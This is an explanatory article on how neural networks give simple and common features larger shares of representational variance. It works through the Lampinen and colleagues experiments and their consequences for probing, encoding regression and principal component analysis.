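# How neural networks favour simple and common features in their representations, and what that does to probing, regression and similarity analysis

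## Measuring how much of a representation a feature occupies

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activities in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer produces the desired outputs. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activities for that input, so a layer of 64 units represents each input as a point in a 64-dimensional space.

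Researchers study these points to find out what a network computes. They look for patterns of activity that correlate with a property of the input, plot the points in two dimensions, or compare them with points from another network or with brain recordings. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines an assumption behind much of this work, that signals carrying more variance matter more to the system. Variance is the spread of the activity across inputs. An analyst who goes by variance will rank a property that moves the point a long way when it changes as more important than one that barely moves it.

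That ranking would mislead if a network computed both properties equally well and did the same thing with both, but still gave one ten times the variance of the other. Testing whether networks do this requires precise definitions of "property" and "the same thing", and a measure of how much of a representation a property occupies.

### Linear and nonlinear features

A feature is a function of the input, such as whether the first bit is 1 or whether the object in the picture is red. Strings of bits are the simplest test inputs because their easy and hard features are clearly distinct.

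A linear feature is one that a weighted sum of the inputs can compute, with a threshold if need be. "The first bit is 1" qualifies: put a weight of 1 on the first bit and 0 on all the others. Exclusive-or (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, does not. To see why, suppose that some weights a and b and a constant c make ax + by + c positive whenever XOR(x, y) is 1, and zero or negative otherwise. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

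- x = 0, y = 0 requires c ≤ 0
- x = 1, y = 0 requires a + c > 0
- x = 0, y = 1 requires b + c > 0
- x = 1, y = 1 requires a + b + c ≤ 0

XOR is a nonlinear feature of two binary inputs x and y. A linear classifier that outputs 1 when ax + by + c > 0 would need a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. It would also need c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both. A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR. Let s = x + y. Then s − 2·max(0, s − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2, and a rectifier unit computes max(0, s − 1).

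Parity extends XOR to more bits: it equals 1 when the sum of the bits is odd. Four-bit parity must be nonlinear too, since holding two of the four bits at 0 leaves the XOR of the other two. Of the 16 possible strings, 8 have an odd sum. Among the 8 strings that begin with a 1, exactly 4 have an odd sum, so the first bit gives no hint of the answer. Neither does any other bit, nor any three of the four together. Rectifier units can still build parity from the sum s of the four bits, because

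s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3)

runs through 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s goes from 0 to 4. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, took four-bit parity as their main hard feature and a single input bit as their easy one. They point out that parity is the harder of the two by several measures at once, among them the smallest rectifier network that can compute it, the number of training updates it takes, and the amount of data a network needs before it gets new inputs right.

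### When two features do the same job

A difference in variance between two features would be unsurprising if the network used one more than the other. Lampinen and colleagues therefore distinguish the work of computing a feature from its "computational role", which is what the feature contributes to the output once it has been computed. In their example, a network has one output for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and another for whether the sentence is grammatical. Grammaticality takes far more computation, but both features have the same computational role because the network simply outputs the value of each.

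Two features are functionally equivalent when the network computes them equally accurately and each is used for one output of the same kind. The controlled experiments also require the features to be statistically independent in the data, so that the network cannot use one as a stand-in for the other. Accuracy is measured on inputs held out of training, because a network can memorise its training examples without computing anything general. Lampinen and colleagues required more than 95% held-out accuracy for every feature, with some exceptions that they flag, and their networks often reached 100%. A representation bias is a difference in variance between functionally equivalent features.

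One can object that a hard feature never has the same role as an easy one, since the network must do more to compute it. Lampinen and colleagues grant that separating a feature's role from the steps needed to compute it is a convention, and that someone else might count the extra steps as part of the role. The convention is easiest to defend at the last layer before the outputs, where only one weighted sum remains for either feature. At an earlier layer, the network may have finished computing the easy feature but not the hard one, so "equivalent" describes their roles less precisely.

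### Decoding and encoding regression

Regression can link a feature to a representation in either direction. Decoding predicts the feature from the representation. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) arrange the activity as a table X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. They then choose a vector w, with one weight per unit, so that Xw is close to the values to be recovered. In work on artificial networks, such a decoder is called a linear probe, a term that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to Alain and Bengio in 2017.

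Encoding regression predicts the activity of every unit from the value of the feature, the reverse of decoding. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) regard the choice of direction as a technical matter if the aim is only to show that the representation contains some information about the feature, because success in either direction would show this.

A decoder can put its weights on one faint direction of the activity and cancel everything else, so its score shows how accurately the feature can be recovered. An encoding regression must predict all the activity from the feature, including activity unrelated to it, so its score shows how much of the total the feature explains. A feature can therefore score perfectly in decoding and close to zero in encoding. Probes are common in interpretability research, but He, Achterberg, Collins and colleagues (2024),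 in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that encoding models were comparatively absent. More recently, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommended reporting reverse predictivity, a score in the encoding direction, alongside a probe's accuracy.

### Computing the variance share

The variance share of a feature is the fraction of a representation's total variance that a linear regression can predict from the feature's value. The steps are these:

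1. Choose a layer. For simple networks Lampinen and colleagues take the penultimate one, immediately before the outputs.
2. Run two separate sets of held-out inputs through the network and record the activity of every unit in that layer. Centre the activity by subtracting each unit's mean across inputs. Without this step a unit with a high but constant activity would appear to carry a strong signal.
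3. On one set of inputs, fit the encoding regression: for every unit, find the slope and constant that predict its activity from the feature with the smallest squared error.
4. On the other set, predict the activity with those same slopes and constants, and compare the errors with the total variance.

The score is

variance share = 1 − (residual variance ÷ total variance).

Total variance is the sum of the variances of all the units, which equals the average squared length of the centred representation. Residual variance is the average squared length of what remains after subtracting the prediction. Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on a validation set and score it on a test set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend this separation in general, because a regression fitted and scored on the same data can look successful even when the activity contains no information. On new inputs, a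 feature's share of the variance can be negative if the fitted slopes predict the activity worse than the mean does, as happened for some features in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

The formula that Lampinen and colleagues print differs slightly from the one above. It divides the squared error by the squared length for each input, then averages the ratios. Their text describes a proportion of the total variance, which is the usual R² of regression and what the formula above gives. The two measures are equal when all centred representations have the same length, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose two inputs have centred representations with squared lengths 1 and 9, and the regression leaves a squared error of 1 on each. The printed formula gives 1 − (1 + 1/9)/2, or 44%, and the formula above gives 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Anyone who reimplements the measure should follow the description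 in the text.

For a feature with only two values, the regression's best prediction for an input is the average representation of all inputs with the same feature value. If D is the distance between the two averages and p is the feature's prevalence (the fraction of inputs that have it), then the variance the feature explains is p(1 − p)D². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present a tenth of the time. A rare feature therefore explains less variance than a balanced one even when both move the representation by the same distance.

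### A 64-unit example

Take a layer of 64 units in a network with two yes/no outputs, one for an easy feature e and one for a hard feature h. Let each feature equal +1 when present and −1 when absent, let both values be equally common, and let e and h be independent. The representation of an input is

3e·u + h·v + noise,

where u and v are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The noise is activity that depends on neither feature, and all of it lies in the 62 directions at right angles to both u and v. Because 3e is always +3 or −3, its variance is 9. The full account looks like this:

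| Direction | What drives it | Variance | Percentage of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | easy feature e | 9 | 50% |
| v | hard feature h | 1 | 5.6% |
| two strong noise directions | noise | 2 each | 11.1% each |
| the other 60 | noise | 1/15 each | 0.4% each |
| all 64 | | 18 | 100% |

The total variance is 18. An encoding regression on e predicts +3u or −3u and leaves a residual variance of 9, so the share of e is 1 − 9/18, or 50%. A regression on h leaves 17, so the share of h is 1 − 17/18, or 5.6%. The difference vectors are 6u and 2v, and a quarter of their squared lengths is 9 and 1, the same variances that the regressions on e and h explain.

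Decoding does not show this gap, because both features can be decoded without error even though 17/18 of the variance is unrelated to h. An input's position along v is exactly +1 or −1, and the sign is the value of h. Its position along u is +3 or −3, which gives e just as reliably.

The first principal component (PC) of a representation is the direction along which it varies most, and each later PC is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the first PC is u, the next two are the strong noise directions, and v is only fourth, even though the noise has no effect on either output. Such high-variance noise is not unusual. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) observe that a network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last layer, and that activity in the remaining directions has no effect on its behaviour. In the example, those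 other 62 directions hold 44% of the variance.

The numbers are invented, but they are modelled on a network that Lampinen and colleagues describe in the same paper, in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one around 5%. In real layers, some of the noise also lies along the features' directions.

### Choices that change the number

A feature's share of the variance is specific to a layer, not to the whole network. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. At the end of the encoder, the half of the network that takes in the string, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance. Just before the outputs, the type of the first bracket explained the most by a wide margin. Researchers must also choose which positions to measure in a transformer, because each layer produces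 a separate list of activities for every symbol in the sequence. For the encoder, Lampinen and colleagues joined all these lists into one long representation. For the decoder, which gives its answers one after another, they measured each feature at the position where the network reports it, so the decoder shares for different features come from different representations.

The result also depends on which total variance is used for normalisation. Suppose the layer in the example had a total variance of 6 halfway through training, of which e explained 3. That is 50% of the variance at the time, but only 17% of the final total of 18. Lampinen and colleagues usually divide by the final total, so a rising curve means that the feature explains a growing amount of variance. They also plot the share of the current total, which makes the early stages easier to see.

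A more drastic option is to rescale every unit to a variance of 1 before measuring. If each direction in the example were a single unit, the total variance would become 64, and e and h would each have a share of 1/64, or 1.6%. This would remove the gap between them, but only by making 60 noise units that barely varied before account for 94% of the variance. If the same directions were spread over many units, rescaling would have a different effect. Shares measured from rescaled activity are therefore not comparable with shares measured from raw activity.

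When features are correlated, separate regressions on each one count some variance twice. Suppose e and h in the example agree on 75% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.5, and nothing else changes. Now h predicts part of the large signal along u. The variance it explains rises from 1 to 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, and its share rises from 5.6% to 18%, though the layer responds to h exactly as before. The share of e rises to 51%. The two shares add up to 69%, while a regression on both features at once explains 56%. One remedy is to report how much each feature adds to a regression that already contains the other, which here is 4.2% for h and 37.5% for e. Lampinen and colleagues avoid the problem in most experiments by building data sets in which the features are independent. In the bracket strings, where string length is related to several of the features, they control for length.

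The number of values a feature can take also affects how much of a representation it occupies. The average representations for the two values of a yes/no feature differ along a single line, but those for a ten-valued feature such as colour can spread over as many as nine directions. The regression then needs a separate 0-or-1 variable for each colour, because a single code from 1 to 10 would force the averages onto one line. When Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on English sentences, the identity of the noun in a given role accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural. They suggest this is because each possible value is in effect a separate output. On this account, features with different numbers of values serve different kinds of output, and for a later set of image experiments the researchers reduced every category to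 two classes before comparing them.

Finally, the share covers only activity that follows the feature's own value, so it leaves out some of the intermediate steps in computing a nonlinear feature. For four-bit parity, the natural first step is to add up the bits. The average sum is 2 both for the 8 strings with an even sum and for the 8 with an odd sum, so a unit that carries the sum adds nothing to parity's share, however much variance it has and however necessary it is to the computation. To catch such activity, Lampinen and colleagues ran a second regression with a separate variable for each possible pattern of the relevant bits, which makes 16 variables for four-bit parity. Any function of the four bits, including their sum and their parity, is a weighted sum of those variables. This method requires the analyst to know beforehand which inputs the feature depends on, which is known in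 a designed experiment but seldom for a network trained on natural data.

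## Testing whether networks favour linear features

To test whether a feature's difficulty affects its share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to output two features that differ mainly in difficulty. The inputs are strings of random bits. The easy feature is the value of a single bit, and the hard feature is the parity of four other bits. Each feature is present in half of the strings, and the network must learn to ignore the remaining bits.

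The network has four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The researchers trained it on 4,096 strings by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights and measured the shares in the last hidden layer.

Lampinen and colleagues give two different input sizes for the experiment, 32 bits in the main text and 64 in the appendix. The size affects how hard parity is to find, since there are 35,960 ways to pick four bits out of 32 and 635,376 ways to pick four out of 64. According to the appendix, the easy bit appears in four copies, which gives both features the same number of inputs. Copying strengthens the easy signal from the start and might have produced a gap by itself. When they used a single copy, the gap shrank slightly but remained.

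### Ten times the variance for the easy bit

By the end of training, the networks computed both features perfectly on held-out strings, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and parity for around 5%. The 64-unit example is modelled on these shares.

The networks learned the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear probe could recover it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Parity, the hard feature, took much longer to learn. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing in absolute terms, especially while accuracy on parity was rising fastest, so learning parity widened the gap between the two features.

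Lampinen and colleagues also examined the 64 units of one network individually. Most responded to the easy feature, and only some of these later acquired a parity signal. The units with the strongest easy signals early in training ended up with the strongest parity signals. Their easy signals also kept growing, so most of them still varied more with the easy feature than with parity. A few units that had started with at least as much signal about the parity bits as about the easy one became somewhat more selective for the parity bits. An analyst who labelled each unit by the feature that explains most of its activity would label many units that carry parity "easy bit".

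Hard features were also sparser, meaning that a decoder relied on fewer units to recover them. To measure this, the researchers rescaled every unit to a variance of 1, trained a logistic regression to decode the feature, and converted the sizes of its weights into proportions. The sparsity score is 0 when the weight is spread evenly over all 64 units and 1 when it is all on one unit. An even spread over 16 units would give 1 − log 16/log 64, or 1/3. Harder features had higher scores even when the network learned them first.

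This score may partly reflect the feature's low variance. The conversion into proportions uses exponentials, so larger weights give more uneven proportions even when their ratio is the same. Weights of 1 and 2 become 27% and 73%, while weights of 2 and 4 become 12% and 88%. A decoder may need larger weights to recover a feature that accounts for little of each unit's activity, which would make the feature look sparser than it is.

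### Four outputs at once

Most networks compute many more than two features. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on 128 data sets, each with four outputs drawn at random from five kinds of feature of varying difficulty. Simpler features again tended to explain more variance. The more linear features a data set contained, the less of the variance its other features explained. Additional hard features raised the shares of simpler ones. Exclusive-or, which is of intermediate difficulty, raised the shares of simpler features and lowered those of features at least as hard as itself.

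Some of this would happen even if the features did not affect one another. Suppose that in the 64-unit example each easy feature has a variance of 9, each hard feature a variance of 1, and the noise a variance of 8. With two easy and two hard features the total is 28, so each easy feature accounts for 32% of the variance and each hard one for 3.6%. Replacing one easy feature with a hard one lowers the total to 20. The remaining easy feature then accounts for 45% and each hard one for 5%, although the layer responds to them exactly as before. The four-output runs cannot distinguish this arithmetic effect from a real interaction. The two-output experiment is better evidence of an interaction, because the easy feature's variance grew in absolute terms.

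The networks in these runs also learned to compute the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were all linear. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the failures to the small training sets. In the runs where the networks failed, the hardest feature's low share may partly reflect incomplete learning.

### Changes of architecture and training

The gap between the easy bit and parity persisted under most changes to the network. It was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller starting weights, while layer width made little difference. Replacing the rectifier with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, narrowed it slightly. The gap appeared with every optimiser (the rule that uses errors to update the weights) that Lampinen and colleagues tried, as long as they did not use dropout.

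Dropout sets a random fraction of the units to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. With plain gradient descent and its variant AdaGrad, the easy feature kept the larger share at every dropout rate at which the network learned the task. With most other optimisers, moderate or high dropout removed or reversed the gap. Networks trained with Adam, a very common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, gave parity a slightly larger share than the easy feature at moderate dropout rates.

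The reversal appeared only at convergence, when further training no longer changed the result. When the networks had reached 90–95% accuracy at computing parity on new strings, the easy feature still dominated under every optimiser. Two analysts who studied the same network at different points in training could therefore disagree about which feature it represents more strongly. In their 2025 overview, Lampinen and colleagues write that the biases "generally persist" under dropout, which summarises these results too loosely.

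How much the reversal matters in practice depends on whether larger networks train long enough to reach it. Lampinen and colleagues expect they usually do not, because developers seldom train models on complex tasks to full convergence. They also found that small transformers on letter-string tasks kept the usual ordering under dropout even at over 99% accuracy, which suggests the reversal is less likely on more complex tasks.

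### Transformers on letters, brackets and sentences

Transformers combine information across the positions of a sequence. Those that Lampinen and colleagues trained had a four-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder.

In the first task, each input was a string of 40 letters from A to I, divided into eight blocks of five letters. Each block determined one feature. If the target for a block is "ABC", the simplest feature is whether all three letters match. This feature is linear because a network can count the matches and check whether the total reaches three. A harder feature is whether all letters but one match, which for a two-letter target is exclusive-or. The hardest is whether the number of matches is odd. The researchers trained transformers on 128 such data sets, shuffling the order of the answers each time.

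Just before the outputs, simpler features explained more variance than complex ones, much as in the fully connected networks. At the end of the encoder, no feature explained much of the total variance. Complexity lowered the variance a feature explained there too, but features that depended on more letters tended to explain more. The number of inputs a feature depends on and the difficulty of computing it had opposite effects here, although in practice features that depend on more inputs are often harder to compute.

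Features that the decoder reported earlier also generally had larger shares of the variance just before the outputs, but the order made little difference at the end of the encoder. Two equally hard features can therefore differ in variance only because one answer comes before the other in the training data. The order may matter because the decoder receives its own earlier answers as input, which could give it more to represent at later positions. The experiment does not test this explanation.

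The second task used strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers reported five features:

- the type of the first bracket
- the type of the first bracket at the deepest level
- the maximum depth
- the number of outermost brackets
- the largest number of brackets directly inside another

As the previous section mentioned, maximum depth had the largest share at the end of the encoder, and the type of the first bracket had the largest share just before the outputs. The type of the first bracket is the only one of the five features that does not depend on the string's structure, so the result near the outputs fits the general pattern, but the encoder result contradicts it.

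The comparison is less strict than the one between a bit and parity, because the transformers did not compute all five features perfectly. A feature might explain little variance just because the network gets it wrong on some inputs. Lampinen and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately a run computed a feature and how much variance that feature explained, but they caution that accuracy varied so little between runs that they might have missed one.

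The third task used English sentences generated from a simple grammar. Some had nested noun–verb pairs, as in "the cat that the dog chases sleeps", and others had the pairs one after another. At the end of the encoder, the type of sentence structure explained the largest share of the variance. Near the outputs, the features with the most possible values explained the most. A noun's identity explained more than its number, as the previous section mentioned, and whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more than its tense (present or past).

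Geometry accounts for part of this effect of the number of answers. The variance of a set of points equals half the average squared distance between two points drawn at random from it. Suppose a feature has k equally common answers, and the average representations for any two of them lie a distance D apart. Two random inputs have different answers with probability (k − 1)/k, so the variance explained is

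D²(k − 1)/(2k).

When equally common answers are all a distance D apart, their variance is 0.25D² for two answers, 0.33D² for three and 0.45D² for ten. It never exceeds 0.5D², which is twice the value for two answers. If a feature explains more than twice as much variance as a balanced yes/no feature in the same layer, having more answers cannot fully explain the difference, and the network must also place them further apart.

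The formula cannot account for the result at the end of the encoder, where sentence structure explained the most variance despite having only two possible values. In both the bracket and sentence tasks, the feature that explained the most variance in the encoder depends on the arrangement of the whole sequence.

### Colour, texture and shape

The distinction between linear and nonlinear features is less exact for images, so the experiments compare features that a network learns quickly with features it learns slowly. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of a single object with one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes, and trained networks to identify all three. Colour is the easiest feature because any single pixel of the object shows it, and shape was the slowest to learn.

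The researchers compared two kinds of convolutional network, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. In the first kind, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The second kind, ResNets, has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. The researchers took measurements at the final pooling layer, which combines activity from different positions in the image, and just before the outputs.

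In the networks without residual connections, colour explained by far the most variance at the pooling layer and had a smaller lead just before the outputs. ResNets strongly favoured shape instead, even though they also learned colour first and shape last. Colour briefly explained the most variance early in their training, but shape soon overtook it. In ResNets, the order in which features reached high accuracy therefore did not predict which one would explain the most variance at the end.

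Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that require information from a large area, such as the outline of an object. The transformers' encoders also have residual connections, and they too favoured features that span much of the input. However, residual connections are not enough on their own to cause this preference, because fully connected networks with them still gave the easy bit a larger share than parity. Their effect could still depend on spatial extent, since the parity bits have no spatial arrangement.

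The ResNets' preference for shape did not hold in a second set of images, each with three objects. For these images, the networks reported the colour, texture and shape of one object, and whether the other two matched in each of these respects. Every question had two possible answers. In both kinds of network, colour and texture now had larger shares than shape. The properties of the single object also had larger shares than the same-or-different relations, which are harder to compute. All these differences were very small by the last layer before the outputs.

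Both the number of answers and the number of objects had changed since the first experiment. To separate their effects, the researchers first kept a single object and reduced each question to two answers. The ResNets still favoured shape, though less strongly. When the researchers then added two objects that were irrelevant to the answer, the ResNets favoured colour and texture. The change in the images therefore seems to have contributed more to the reversal than the change in the number of answers.

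### When two features compete for one label

In all these experiments each feature has its own output, so the network has to represent all of them. In ordinary training, several features often predict the same label, and the network can use any of them. Hermann and Lampinen studied this case in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They trained convolutional networks on images in which two features, such as colour and shape, always went together, so either one could predict the label. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its layers, using images in which the features varied independently.

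When two features both predicted the label, the probes recovered one much better than the other. They recovered colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. The same order held in untrained networks. In some layers, the less recoverable feature was harder to decode after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

Shape was thus easier than texture for these networks, but in the 2024 images it was the slowest of the three features to learn. The 2020 images differed in having randomly rotated objects and more complicated textures. Researchers therefore cannot assume that either feature is always harder and have to measure difficulty on their own data.

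A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a fully connected network to predict a label from 32-bit strings. An exclusive-or feature in one half of the bits matched the label 90% of the time, and a linear feature in the other half matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the data set. To measure how much the network relied on each feature, they tested it on strings where the other feature carried no information about the label. When the linear feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the exclusive-or feature.

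Probes could recover the exclusive-or feature reliably only when the network was using it. The *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”* tests whether the feature was still present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Nonlinear decoders with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on more examples, did little better. A feature can therefore become nearly impossible to decode when the network relies on another feature to predict the same label. In the two-output networks, by contrast, parity remained perfectly available to the outputs but accounted for a small share of the variance.

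Shah and colleagues (2020) found an extreme form of this competition. They joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task with a method that ranks the components of a network by their spectrum and treats the highest-ranked as its most important features. It reports that this method can help find networks that use the photograph, so complete reliance on the easier feature may not be inevitable.

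### Networks trained on natural data

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) provide the closest counterpart in a realistic network in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the outputs. They found these features through dictionary learning rather than defining them in advance. Dictionary learning looks for a large set of directions such that a weighted sum of them reproduces the layer's activity for each image.

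Fel and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network a linear probe can recover it. Their score is

complexity = 1 − the average, over layers, of Var(z) × R²,

where z is the feature's value and R² is the fraction of its variance that the probe predicts. Take a feature with a variance of 1 in a network with ten measured layers. If the probe reaches an R² of 0.9 at every layer, the complexity is 0.1. If it reaches 0.9 at the last layer and 0 before that, the complexity is 0.91. Features with low scores included the colours of sky and sea, while whiskers and insect legs had some of the highest.

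Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and the time it took to become decodable. By the end of training they were also less important on average, where a feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to the network's score for a class. There was no such relationship after the first pass through the training data. The complex features still mattered as a group, since progressively removing them made the network perform noticeably worse.

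These findings agree with the controlled experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues cite them as evidence that similar biases occur in larger models. But the two sets of results measure different things. Importance is a feature's contribution to the output, and the features in this network were not functionally equivalent to begin with. Fel and colleagues raise the possibility that a simple feature might be important because it is common. Their complexity and importance scores could also be linked through the feature's variance, because a feature with larger values has lower complexity and higher importance, all else being equal. They expect the variance to be around 1 for most features, which would limit this problem. Dictionary learning is also designed to reproduce as much of the layer's activity as possible, so it may miss complex features that account for very little variance.

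For large language models, there may be no published experiment yet that compares the variance explained by equally accurate easy and hard features. Recent studies measure how much variance particular features explain, but they don't make that comparison. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), for example, examines a transformer as it completes sentences that require it to pick the right name. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few learned directions, reproduced 99.7% of the variance at the position where the model gives its answer. The 15 directions that responded selectively to names explained only 30.7%.

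*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that a single direction tracking a score for states of mind accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of representations from text models. That is a lot for one direction, since the average direction in a layer of 1,000 units accounts for 0.1%. The study does not show whether a harder feature would have accounted for less.

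*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the idea to multilingual models as well, to explain why a model that learned a fact in one language may fail to recall it in another. It proposes that language identity dominates the representation when it is both useful for prediction and easy to extract from the text, so the model represents the same fact separately in different languages. The experiments vary the training data and how text is split into tokens. They measure how well facts transfer between languages, which tests a consequence of the imbalance in the representation more than the imbalance itself.

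A few "rogue" dimensions in pretrained transformers will also complicate the missing comparison. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, notes that these dimensions have exceptionally high means and variances. Centring removes the high means but not the high variances, so these dimensions can dominate the total and make every other feature's share look tiny. The study avoids this by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before the analysis. This rescaling changes what a share means, as the previous section showed, so it would be best to report shares both with and without it.

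### What to expect of an untested network

In a fully connected network with separate yes/no outputs, a linear feature will probably explain several times as much of the variance in the last hidden layer as a parity-like feature, and the difference will probably be larger if the network is deep. This is less likely if the developers trained the network to convergence with dropout and Adam, in which case the parity-like feature may explain slightly more.

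In a transformer, which features are likely to have larger shares depends on the layer. Near the outputs, they are likely to be features that are simple, have many possible values or come early in the sequence of answers. At the end of an encoder, a feature that depends on the structure of the whole input may have the largest share even if it is harder to compute. For an image network with residual connections, the evidence does not support a prediction about whether colour or shape will have the larger share, because adding objects to the picture reversed their order.

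Hermann and Lampinen recommend decoding features from an untrained copy of the network as a first check on which features the network might use, since this takes little compute. In their experiments, it correctly indicated which of two features a network would rely on when both predicted the same label. It predicts shares of variance less reliably when every feature has its own output. In the 2024 experiments, for example, shape took up more of the variance in the ResNets' representations than colour did, although colour was easier. Features in a large pretrained model also differ in how common they are and how much the model uses them, so the safest assumption is that their shares are unequal, in an order that has to be measured.

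## Testing whether networks favour common features

In the experiments on easy and hard features, each yes/no feature was present in half of the examples. Natural data are seldom so balanced. Most photographs, for example, contain no bicycle. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether prevalence affects a feature's share of the variance by training fully connected networks to output four features at once, two linear and two parities. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in only 10%, so the input bit for the rare linear feature was 0 in 90% of the strings.

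The researchers used 32,768 training strings, eight times as many as in the two-feature experiment, and trained 32 networks from different random starting weights. Although the networks computed all four features perfectly, the rare linear feature explained less of the variance in the last hidden layer than the common linear one, and the same was true of the parity features. The paper plots these amounts in a bar chart but does not give the numbers.

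Perfect accuracy matters to this result because a network that always answered "absent" for a feature present in 10% of cases would be right 90% of the time. One that missed half the positive cases but made no other mistakes would reach 95%, the researchers' usual threshold.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a common feature effectively receives more training updates, so the network learns it earlier. For example, the update to a weight is proportional to the activity it multiplies, so the weights on an input bit don't change while that bit is 0. However, a rare feature would explain less variance than a common one even if the network had learned both in exactly the same way.

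### How much of the gap is arithmetic

As the first section showed, a yes/no feature explains a variance of p(1 − p)D², where p is its prevalence and D is the length of its difference vector. If D stays the same, lowering p from 50% to 10% cuts this variance by 64%.

In the 64-unit example, an input sits at +3 along the easy feature e's direction if e is present and at −3 if it is absent. If e is present in only 10% of inputs, the average position is −2.4. Nine inputs in ten are 0.6 away from the average and one in ten is 5.4 away, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 5.4², or 3.24. The rest of the layer still has a variance of 9, so e's share of the total variance falls from 50% to 26%. The table shows the results at other prevalences when the hard feature h stays balanced.

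| Prevalence of e | Variance explained by e | Share of e | Share of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 6.75 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 3.24 | 26% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 0.36 | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.4% | 11.1% |

If e's prevalence is below about 2.9%, e explains less variance than h, even though its difference vector is three times as long as h's. An analyst who compared an easy, rare feature with a hard, common one could conclude that this network favours hard features.

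The factor p(1 − p) is also the same for a feature present in 90% of inputs as for one present in 10%. This factor alone therefore gives the greatest advantage to features present in about half of inputs, and as little to features that are almost always present as to those that are almost always absent.

Lampinen and colleagues drew their training, validation and test strings from the same distribution, so the rare features were also rare in the test set, and none of their analyses corrects for this. They measured difference vectors only in networks with one easy and one hard feature, both balanced. Their experiment therefore shows that rare features explain less variance in a sample with the same prevalences as the training data, but not whether the networks also respond less strongly to a rare feature when it is present.

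Their chart could partly answer this. All four shares are fractions of the same total variance, so if the difference vectors of two features are equally long, the rare feature's bar should be 36% as high as the common feature's. A lower bar would mean that the network separates the two values of the rare feature less than those of the common one. If, for example, the common feature explained 40% of the variance and the rare one 10%, the ratio would be 0.25. Dividing this by 0.36 gives 0.69, the ratio of the squared lengths, so the rare feature's difference vector would be 83% as long as the common one's.

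A direct test would run the same trained networks on new strings in which each feature is present half the time. The analyst would re-centre the activity on these strings, fit the encoding regressions and compare the shares. If the features are independent, comparing the lengths of the difference vectors would give the same answer without new strings. If they are not, a feature's difference vector also includes the effects of other features that tend to occur with it. For example, photographs of bicycles show streets more often than other photographs do, and balancing the set for bicycles would not remove that correlation.

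The share of variance a feature explains in a natural sample is still worth reporting, because principal component analysis of that sample will miss a rare feature whether its low variance comes from how the network learned or simply from how seldom the feature occurs.

### Sensitivity to common hues and orientations

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that networks respond more strongly to common properties. It measures how much a layer's activity changes when the orientation or hue of an image changes slightly. The layer's sensitivity is the squared size of this change. Because sensitivity is a change per step in orientation or hue, it does not depend on how many test images have a given hue, and the p(1 − p) factor does not affect it.

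Two convolutional networks and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet were all most sensitive to changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical, the most frequent orientations in natural images. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. Training networks on images rotated by 45 degrees increased their sensitivity to diagonal orientations, but some of the preference for horizontal and vertical remained. The researchers traced part of the remaining preference to the way certain networks pool activity over a rectangular grid.

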